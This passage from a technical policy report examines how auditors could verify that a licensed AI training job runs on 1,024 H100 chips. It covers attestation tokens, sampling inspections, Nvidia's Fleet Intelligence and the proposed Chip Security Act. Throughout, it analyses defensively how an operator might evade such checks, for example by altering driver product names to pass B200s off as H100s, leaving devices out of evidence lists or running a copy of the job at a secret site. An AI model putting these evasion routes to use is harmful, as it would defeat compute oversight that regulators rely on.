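6. The verifier checks all nine reports, confirms that the virtual machine contains the agreed launcher and that the GPUs are GH100s, and recalculates d.
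7. The launcher sends the job to those GPUs over the encrypted channels.

The relying party learns that the job registered as c started on eight GH100s, but not what the job is. The launcher can sign later messages with the private session key, so the verifier can tell that they come from the same run.

This evidence can be trusted only if the launcher can, because software in the virtual machine can put any value in the report data field. Both sides therefore have to inspect the launcher and be able to reproduce its measurements. In *Challenging the Boundaries of Confidential Computing for AI* (2025), the security firm CENSUS tested how far this is possible on Google Cloud servers with H100s. It rebuilt a virtual machine's software and matched one of the processor's measurement registers exactly, but didn't calculate another in advance. It could also reproduce the hash of the virtual machine's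 firmware, although part of the firmware's source code remained closed.

CENSUS also found that Intel holds keys it could use to certify new attestation keys. The relying party therefore has to trust Intel as well as Nvidia. CENSUS advises clients to check the measurements and report data themselves instead of relying on a verification service's verdict.

If every job uses the same launcher image, the virtual machine's measurements don't help anyone recognise a particular job. The operator should also choose a new salt for each job, so that two jobs with the same code have different commitments. The verifier could still use the commitment c to recognise a restart of the same job.

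Even a perfect binding supports only the claim that H100s are present and running the authorised job. It can't rule out B200s, because the operator owns the model and can run a second copy on them. The H100s could work through the job slowly while the B200s finish the same job elsewhere.

### A joint token for the processor and GPUs

Engineers at Microsoft, Intel and Nvidia have proposed a common format for joint results on Microsoft's Azure cloud in *EAT Attestation Result (EAR) profile for Intel(r) Trust Domain Extensions (TDX)* (Kostal, Yeluri and colleagues, 2026). The version discussed here, published in May, is a working draft that the IETF has not adopted as a standard.

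The token has separate results for the processor, the virtual machine and each GPU. A field called `ear_all_submods_bound` shows whether the verifier could prove that these components belong together ("true", "false" or "unknown"). The field is optional, so the relying party has to require it and accept only "true". Another optional field holds a nonce that all the components share, which would suit d. The draft has no field for a job, but its section on the virtual machine includes a `client_payload` that could hold c.

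The token can also contain a temporary public key for sending secrets to the virtual machine. A customer renting a server could encrypt a model and use the public key to send the model's decryption key only after the server passes verification. This gives less protection in the 1,024-chip case, because the operator already has the model and can decrypt it without anyone's permission.

A relying party should check the token's details as well as its overall status. A revised draft by Kostal and colleagues from July 2026 includes a sample token with the overall status "affirming", even though the token lists the processor's security status as out of date and some GPU components as missing from the reference files. Its `hwmodel` field decodes to GH100, but the GPU components that did match have names beginning with GB100. The sample is only an illustration, but a relying party that read `hwmodel`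 alone would accept this apparently Blackwell chip as a Hopper one. Relying parties should reject tokens whose fields are inconsistent.

The joint token also discloses more than a GPU's token does. It includes a number that identifies the physical server, an identifier for the virtual machine and the version of its operating system. A trusted checker could remove these details before passing on the result.

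Kostal and colleagues assume that the virtual machine's components stay the same after it starts. The token describes them only at the moment of collection, so if the operator replaces a failed server, the new one needs a new check. The draft also assumes that GPUs don't share confidential data directly over NVLink. Large training jobs normally depend on such sharing, so the 1,024-chip job would probably need a different trust model from the draft's.

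### From one server to 128

A second draft, *An EAT Profile for Composite Platform Attestation* (Sun, Krishnamurthy and Golizadeh Mojarad, 2026), addresses the list of devices in a server. It proposes that a security chip in the server sign one token containing hashes of every device's evidence. All the devices use the same nonce, and the verifier still checks each device's own signature. The 1,024-chip cluster would produce 128 of these tokens, one per server.

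The security chip's signature doesn't prove that the list is complete. If software on the server leaves out a B200 when it collects the evidence, the token is still valid. Sun and colleagues therefore expect the verifier to compare the list with a separate, trusted statement of what the server should contain. If the statement lists eight H100s and only seven appear, the server would fail the check, but a B200 added later could stay hidden if nobody updated the statement. Their format also doesn't prove where a device is, so another machine could answer the challenge in place of the one running the job.

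The servers can check one another to keep outsiders from joining the job. NVFlare's *Confidential Computing* describes how Nvidia's software for training models across organisations does this. Each participant examines the others' attestation tokens and can refuse to join or exchange models if a token breaks that participant's rules. In the 1,024-chip cluster, each launcher could accept connections only from servers that have passed the check and registered the same commitment c. The 128 servers form 8,128 pairs, so having one coordinator check every server and issue it a certificate for the job would be simpler.

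O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, suggest building a similar restriction into the hardware. Encrypted links between accelerators could show which chips are connected and, if regulators authorised it, limit how many connect. They present this as a subject for research.

### Certificates for the work itself

The launcher records what the operator started, but a program can do something different once it is running. Baker and colleagues propose hardware-backed workload certificates, which would be records, signed by the chips, of how the chips produced their results. A certificate could link a model to the code and training data it came from, or a piece of text to the model and prompt that produced it. According to Baker and colleagues, developers have already released a limited version as open-source software.

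When loading a job, the operator would declare whether it was training or inference and where the system would hold the model's weights, training data and user data. Trusted system software would then check the declaration against the code and the movement of data. It couldn't rely on the job's output alone, because a dishonest operator could hide the weights of a forbidden model inside a harmless-looking file.

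The set of certificates also has to be complete, or the operator could withhold the one for a forbidden job. Each chip could keep a secure count of the certificates it has issued. Another solution is to record the GPU-hours behind each certificate and compare the total with the cluster's capacity. In 14 days, 1,024 chips provide 344,064 GPU-hours. If the certificates covered only 300,000, the missing hours would equal about 131 chips working for the whole period. This comparison works only if the verifier knows how many chips there are and the operator claims to have kept nearly all of them running.

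| Part of the scheme | Purpose | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Secure boot that stays on | Keeps the certificate software running | Hardware and firmware on which nobody can secretly disable it |
| Protected signing key | Shows that the certificate came from the chip | Well-tested security hardware that resists extraction by a state |
| Checks on the declaration | Confirm the code, model and data | Methods that still work when the operator disguises them |
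| Certificate counter | Reveals withheld certificates | Protected storage, such as fuses, linked to the certificate software |

Firmware updates might supply some of these parts. Baker and colleagues think an update could remove the option to turn off secure boot, although hardware makers' earlier attempts had exploitable flaws. Faults in the silicon are harder to correct. Replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

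A claim about chip class needs only a small part of this scheme. The certificate could contain the class, the number of chips, the GPU-hours and the commitment c, and leave out any description of the model or data.

### How many chips to check

The verifier can request signed reports from all 1,024 enrolled chips because the process is automatic. Sampling is more useful for slow checks, such as opening a server to confirm that its modules are H100s and not H200s.

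Let N be the number of enrolled chips, D the number that belong to the wrong class and n the number the verifier checks. Each wrong chip has a probability of 1 − n/N of escaping the sample, so the probability that all of them escape is approximately:

(1 − n/N)^D

For a 95% chance of finding at least one, this must be no more than 0.05, which gives:

n ≈ N × (1 − 0.05^(1/D))

| Wrong chips among 1,024 | Share of the cluster | Random checks needed |
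|---|---|---|
| 102 | 10% | about 30 |
| 51 | 5% | about 59 |
| 10 | 1% | about 265 |
| 1 | 0.1% | about 973 |

The formula slightly overstates the number of checks needed. An exact calculation for sampling without repeats gives 57 checks if 51 chips are wrong and 264 if 10 are. If 10 stray B200s wouldn't matter but 51 would, the inspectors need less than a quarter as many checks.

The calculation assumes that the verifier chooses individual chips at random. Choosing whole servers would give access to eight GPUs at a time, but would be less likely to detect wrong chips concentrated in a few servers. If the 10 wrong chips were all in two servers, checking 33 random servers, or 264 chips, would find a wrong chip only 45% of the time. A 95% chance would require checking 99 of the 128 servers.

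The operator also must not be able to swap chips after it learns which ones the verifier has chosen. Inspectors could announce each choice at the server door and watch the machine until they finish. If the operator fears that inspectors will choose servers to spy on particular jobs, both sides can contribute random numbers to the selection. Each side first gives the other a hash of its number, so neither can change its number after seeing the other's.

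Every check must also identify the class correctly. If a test recognised only 80% of wrong chips, finding one of the 51 would take about 73 checks instead of 59.

Finally, the list has to be honest, because no sample can include a chip that isn't on it.

### Chips that never enrolled

An unlisted chip doesn't answer challenges, so the verifier has to look for other signs of it. The methods below draw mainly on Baker and colleagues, who consider several of them too easy to evade to rely on alone.

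| Method | What it could find | What it exposes | How an operator might evade it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inventories and custody checks | Chips missing from their declared locations | The fleet's size and locations | Using chips sold before tracking began |
| Sales and financial records | Purchases of B200s that the operator hasn't declared | Suppliers, prices and expansion plans | Forging records or buying through another company |
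| Site inspection | Extra servers, hidden rooms and unexplained cables | The building's layout and equipment | Running the chips at another site |
| Limit on power capacity | Too little power for a large number of extra chips | The site's maximum power | Turning off H100s to free power for B200s |
| Limit on network capacity | Too slow a connection for outside chips to share the job | The maximum speed of outside links | Running the whole job elsewhere |

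Custody checks would follow chips from manufacture to destruction. Inspectors would visit a random sample and compare each chip's location and owner with the records, perhaps using cameras and identifiers that are hard to fake. Baker and colleagues suggest exempting people who own small numbers of chips. They acknowledge that chips already in use would be hard to add, though inspectors might confirm many of their locations retrospectively.

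Site inspections have a precedent in the International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks a nuclear facility's design during construction to make sure it has no hidden rooms or pipes. Satellite images could help inspectors find undeclared data centres, but not ones that are underwater or disguised as another kind of building.

A limit on power reveals much less than a power trace, which can show when chips are training. At full power, 1,024 H100s draw about 717 kilowatts. If the room's power supply could provide at most 50 kilowatts more for accelerators, the operator could add 50 B200s at full power, which together have the peak speed of about 114 H100s. But the operator could also turn off half of the H100s and use the freed power to run 358 B200s, which are as fast as roughly 810 H100s. The limit is therefore useful only if the verifier also has evidence that the H100s are busy.

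Limiting outside connections can also reveal little about the workload. In the earlier example of a 17-billion-parameter model, each training step took about one second. A full set of updates in 16-bit numbers is 34 gigabytes, which would take 34 seconds to send over a connection limited to one gigabyte per second. Outside chips could therefore hardly take part in every step, although training methods that exchange updates less often would weaken this protection.

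Network taps could show more by recording the data servers exchange. At 100 gigabytes per second, the recordings would fill a one-terabyte drive in about 10 seconds, so the tap would have to take samples. The samples could contain parts of the model or training data. Baker and colleagues propose analysing them on computers that both sides have secured. However, a class check doesn't justify this much access if a simple limit on the connection is enough.

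None of these physical measures would catch an operator that ran the entire job on B200s at a secret site. Baker and colleagues recommend employee interviews and whistleblower programmes, which could reveal such a site without giving the verifier access to the operator's computers. These are relatively easy to set up, but a small and loyal team might keep the secret.

If the licence covers only the 1,024-chip job, the least intrusive arrangement is probably to put the enrolled servers in a separate room, inspect the room before the job starts, limit its outside connections and seal it until the job ends. The verifier would still need custody checks or information from employees to detect a copy of the job running elsewhere.

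### Audit sheet for the 1,024-chip job

The sheet below assumes a separate room and an agreed launcher. The verifier keeps the detailed evidence, and the relying party receives only the results in the third column. If a report is missing or a firmware measurement is unmatched, the first step is to repeat the check.

| Part of the claim | Evidence collected | Result disclosed | Signs of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
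| Class | Signed reports from every chip, and inspection of about 59 random modules to confirm the exact product | Pass or fail | A hardware model other than GH100, a module that isn't an H100 SXM, or results that disagree |
| Number | Device identifiers, or pseudonyms if the chips support them | 1,024 different chips, or fail | A repeated identifier or a missing chip |
| Period | Reports at the start and end, and at random times between them | Pass or fail for the 14 days | A late answer, or a replacement server that hasn't passed a new check |
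| Link to the job | Joint processor and GPU reports from all 128 servers, each containing the registered commitment | Commitment matches, or fail | An unknown launcher, a different commitment, or components that the verifier can't prove belong together |
| No other accelerators | Room inspection, seals, power and network limits, and custody records | Pass, fail or unresolved | A broken seal, an unexplained cable, or B200 purchases with no declared location |

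## Chip verification in law and commercial use

Nvidia's monitoring service, Fleet Intelligence, can give operators a signed list of their chips to hand to an auditor. It also sends Nvidia detailed data on how heavily the chips are used, and it provides no signed evidence of chip class for H100s. American laws and bills on chip verification mostly concern where chips are and who uses them, but regulators can't apply some of these measures without knowing the type of chip.

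### What Fleet Intelligence collects

The operator installs a program, called an agent, on each server. As Nvidia's *Architecture* explains, the agent reads data from the GPUs through Nvidia's driver and management software and sends it to a service that Nvidia hosts. The table combines the default intervals in Nvidia's *Configuration* with items from Nvidia's *Data Collection Rationale* and from pkg.go.dev's *attestation* (2026), which documents part of the agent's code.

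| Type of data | Default interval | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Inventory | One hour | GPU product name, serial number and UUID, hostname, IP addresses, driver and VBIOS versions |
| Telemetry | One minute | Power, temperature, memory in use, activity of the matrix units, traffic over NVLink |
| Attestation | 24 hours | Signed evidence, certificate, nonce, GPU architecture |

Some of the telemetry gives information about the workload. The agent records how busy the matrix units are in different number formats, and Nvidia notes that the integer figure helps with tuning inference on quantised models, which store their parameters in fewer bits. One reading a minute is too slow to follow the steps of a training run, but it shows when a job starts and ends. The agent can also be set to take a reading every second, the rate at which Rahman and Tajdari's classifier recognised training. A hostname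 can also reveal which project a server is used for if the operator names its servers after projects.

A cluster of 128 servers would send about 2.6 million telemetry exports in 14 days at the default rate. Checking each chip's class daily over the same period takes only 14 attestations per chip.

Nvidia publishes some limits on what the agent collects. The agent is read-only and, according to Nvidia's launch announcement, "only collects machine telemetry and state data". The list of collected data has no fields for models, prompts, training data or job names. Nvidia has also published the agent's source code, so operators can check these limits.

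The launch announcement, the list of collected data and Nvidia's *Fleet Intelligence User Guide (v1.1)* set no comparable limit on what Nvidia may infer from telemetry, including whether a customer is training a model. The service keeps data for 365 days unless the customer changes the period. Nvidia also collects anonymous fault data from all installations.

An operator can turn off telemetry, events and health details through separate settings while leaving inventory and attestation on. This would be close to a check of class alone, though Nvidia would still receive serial numbers and IP addresses. The agent also has an offline mode, described in Nvidia's *Usage*, that writes data to local files. A relying party would need to agree on the settings with the operator in advance, because the operator can also turn off attestation.

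### How well it establishes class

For Blackwell chips, Fleet Intelligence sends the signed evidence described earlier to Nvidia's remote attestation service, and the inventory report can include the resulting hardware model and chip identifier. This attestation identifies the die, but the exact product name still comes from software on the server. The agent attests these chips outside confidential-computing mode, so the operator avoids that mode's slowdown.

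Nvidia's *RPM Installation* lists Hopper as supported "without attestation", so the record of an H100 depends on a product name that the operator could falsify.

This gap would help an operator that wanted to hide B200s under an H100 licence. If it altered its driver in the way described earlier, the lack of attestation would look normal, because real H100s have none either. Passing off H100s as B200s would be riskier, because the operator would have to explain why none of the chips had a valid attestation.

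Operators can download a signed version of the inventory report, which Nvidia recommends for audits and regulatory compliance. According to Nvidia's *Reports*, anyone with the company's public key can confirm that its service produced the file and that nobody has altered it since. But the driver supplies the chip names, and the signature doesn't prove that they match the hardware. The report may also be incomplete, since the operator can filter it by date, location or tag before downloading it, and can leave servers out of the service.

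The signature covers the whole file, so the operator can't remove sensitive columns before passing it on. The fields in Nvidia's *Get inventory report* include serial numbers, IP addresses, each server's latitude and longitude, and the dates the operator enrolled and removed it. A relying party that needs only the class and number of chips would learn far more from this report than from a reduced token.

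An auditor should read the detailed results as well as the summary. In Nvidia's sample response, the integrity check is "Verified" even though the overall attestation result is false and there is a nonce mismatch error. The sample is only an illustration, but an auditor who relied on "Verified" alone would have accepted that server. Version 1.9 of Nvidia's *Fleet Intelligence* renamed the field from `integrityCheck` to `verificationCheck`, according to its release notes, so automated audit rules may need to accept both names.

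### Nvidia's requirement for overseas clouds

In December 2025, Nvidia described the service as opt-in and managed by the customer. On 30 November 2026, it announced that it would make the service compulsory for some "neoclouds" (cloud companies that specialise in AI) outside the United States. These companies will have to use it to verify which chips they have and where the chips are, for Commerce Department audits, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*.

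Nvidia said the service already covered more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs. The figure doesn't separate Hopper from Blackwell GPUs, so it doesn't show how many of them provide signed evidence.

Nvidia will also inspect customers' sites after delivery. The stated purpose is to check that chips are still in their authorised locations, but if inspectors examine the modules, the visits could also partly make up for the lack of attestation on Hopper chips. According to TechRadar's *Protecting US national security and advancing US technological leadership are core priorities*, Nvidia has not disclosed enforcement procedures or penalties.

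It is unclear from press accounts of the announcement whether a neocloud may turn off telemetry. An audit of chip identity and location does not require telemetry. If Nvidia requires the default settings, it will hold up to a year of activity data on each company that has to use the service, and some of those companies may compete with Nvidia's other customers.

### The Chip Security Act

The proposed Chip Security Act would require a way to locate exported AI chips. Senator Tom Cotton introduced it in May 2025, and members of both parties introduced a matching bill in the House. Infobae reported on 13 November 2026 that the Senate was considering adding it and two other chip security measures to the annual defence bill. On 30 November, according to IANS, the House Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, was still calling for the defence bill to include limits on technology reaching China, so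 Congress had apparently not settled the matter by then.

Infobae describes three methods that the bill would accept. The table judges each one as evidence of chip class, which is not its purpose.

| Method | Does it establish class? | What else it collects | Who sees it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Site inspection | Yes, if inspectors open the servers and can recognise the modules | The building's layout and other equipment | The inspectors |
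| Sworn statement from the company | Only if the company is honest | Whatever the company has to declare | The authority that receives the statement |
| Signal from the chip | The die, if the signal includes an attestation report | The chip's identity and approximate location | Whoever runs the servers that receive the signal |

The duty in each case is to show the chip's location. An exporter could show that a chip was still in Malaysia without proving whether it was an H100 or a B200.

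### Why a location check needs the chip's identity

Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains the most discussed way to locate a chip using a signal from it. A trusted server at a known location sends the chip a challenge, the chip returns a signed reply, and the server measures the delay. Light travels about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip whose reply arrives within 10 milliseconds of the challenge being sent can be no more than 1,500 kilometres away. If the server is in Kuala Lumpur, that rules out mainland China. A slow reply is inconclusive because network congestion could have caused it.

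The method depends on the signature because, without it, a smuggler could move the chip to China and leave an ordinary computer in Malaysia to answer in its place. The signature would force the smuggler to forward each challenge to the real chip, which would add to the delay.

If the reply is a full attestation report, it also identifies the individual die, so the server can check class and location together. A class check can hide which H100 answered, but a location check for smuggled chips has to show whether a particular set of chips is still in place, which an anonymous reply from some H100 in Malaysia wouldn't do.

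Anonymous attestation might offer a compromise. If future chips supported it, the manufacturer could issue a separate group of credentials for the chips exported under one licence. The server could then use pseudonyms to count the chips that responded from within range, without learning their serial numbers.

Nvidia has developed its own location check. In December 2025, TRT World reported that the check used the chips' confidential-computing functions and delays in communication with Nvidia's servers, and that Nvidia planned to offer it first on Blackwell. PC Guide's *Nvidia can now track the location of AI GPUs*, citing Reuters, said the check could identify the country a chip was in. The inventory report gives a latitude and longitude, but Nvidia's description of the field doesn't explain how the service obtains them. An auditor should ask whether they come from measured delays or from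 the server's internet address, which an operator can disguise more easily.

### The remote-access rule and chip type

The Commerce Department announced its remote-access rule on 16 November 2026. According to IANS, it argued that companies could otherwise evade restrictions on American technology by renting computing from data centres in third countries. Because the rule limits total processing performance, regulators need to know the chips' class as well as their number.

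Fleet Intelligence could provide part of this information. The inventory report lists the number and type of chips in a data centre, but not the companies that rent them. Those names would have to come from the data centre's own customer records. Nvidia says it is implementing the rule and supports legislation to give the rule explicit authority, which suggests that the rule's current legal basis may be open to dispute.

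Licences to export H200s to China also restrict who uses the chips. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) reports that exporters must identify downstream users, restrict resale and prevent unauthorised remote access. The institute expects these conditions to be hard to enforce because companies can redirect chips after import and shell companies can hide who benefits. A signed report from an H200 identifies the chip but not its user, so it wouldn't solve this problem.

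None of the measures described here requires an operator to prove which class of chip is running a job. The closest existing duty to establish a chip's type is the laboratory review that the January 2026 rule requires before export to China. That review takes place before the buyer receives the chips, so it can't show which chips later run a particular job.

### The dispute over tracking

The sponsors of the Chip Security Act said in 2025 that the necessary technology already existed, and some evidence supports them. Transformer reported that researchers had demonstrated a location check on H100s, and Gu and colleagues confirmed that the chips contain a suitable signing key. Bill Foster, one of the House sponsors, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could comply, though they never put it in writing. But a demonstration on a willing owner's chips doesn't show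 how the method would perform against a smuggler.

In July 2025, the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, and other industry groups asked for a review of technical feasibility before Congress legislated. In March 2026, the association objected that the requirements were new, unproven and potentially unworkable. A public trial would answer much of this objection if it reported how often genuine chips failed the check and how often testers were able to spoof it. Nvidia could contribute failure rates from the daily attestations it already runs.

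Cost is a weaker objection. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a research group, estimated that the system would need 100 to 500 new servers at about $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total. It estimated that the firmware update would cost less than $1 million. According to Infobae, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, another research group, concluded in September 2026 that a signal from the chip would be the cheapest permitted method.

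The bill's 180-day deadline is a more serious problem, because major changes to a chip's design usually take two to three years. Using the keys already inside the chips would avoid a redesign, but even the institute's optimistic estimate for that approach was about six months, which leaves almost no time for testing. Letting exporters rely on inspections at first would give manufacturers more time.

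Nvidia maintains that its chips have no tracking hardware, kill switches or backdoors. This is consistent with the new requirement for neoclouds, because Fleet Intelligence is software that uses an identity key already in the chip. In practice, though, Nvidia can track the chips of any company that has to run the software. Nvidia has also questioned the need for stronger measures, telling MIT Technology Review in October 2026 that authorities and journalists had found only an insignificant amount of diversion.

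China's cybersecurity regulator has asked Nvidia whether location features could give the United States access to secure systems. The agent's read-only design and public source code partly address this concern, because Chinese engineers can inspect what it collects. The GPU's closed firmware is harder to check, and Fleet Intelligence does not let foreign regulators inspect it.

Chinese officials may also fear that a location check will lead to remote control. The Chip Security Act would let officials find chips but not disable them. Foster plans to propose a stricter law in 2027 requiring each advanced processor to verify its licence before connecting. A chip that needed American permission to operate would come much closer to having a kill switch, and open-source software would not reassure its owner. A guarantee that the chip keeps working after a failed check would address the fear, but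 it would also remove the enforcement power that Foster wants.

Other critics of the Act warn that tracking could drive foreign customers to Chinese suppliers such as Huawei. Chips that reported only their class and approximate location would worry those customers less. But no technical feature can fully resolve the objection, because some buyers may refuse any American check on principle.

Baker and colleagues want verification that rival states could accept. Fleet Intelligence is poorly suited to this because Nvidia makes the chips, checks the evidence, stores the data and signs the report. Rival states would have more reason to trust the inspected enclave described earlier, backed by physical inspections. The Chip Security Act's provision for site inspections comes closest to this approach, but those inspections would serve American export controls. The bill gives other countries no matching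 right to inspect chips in the United States.
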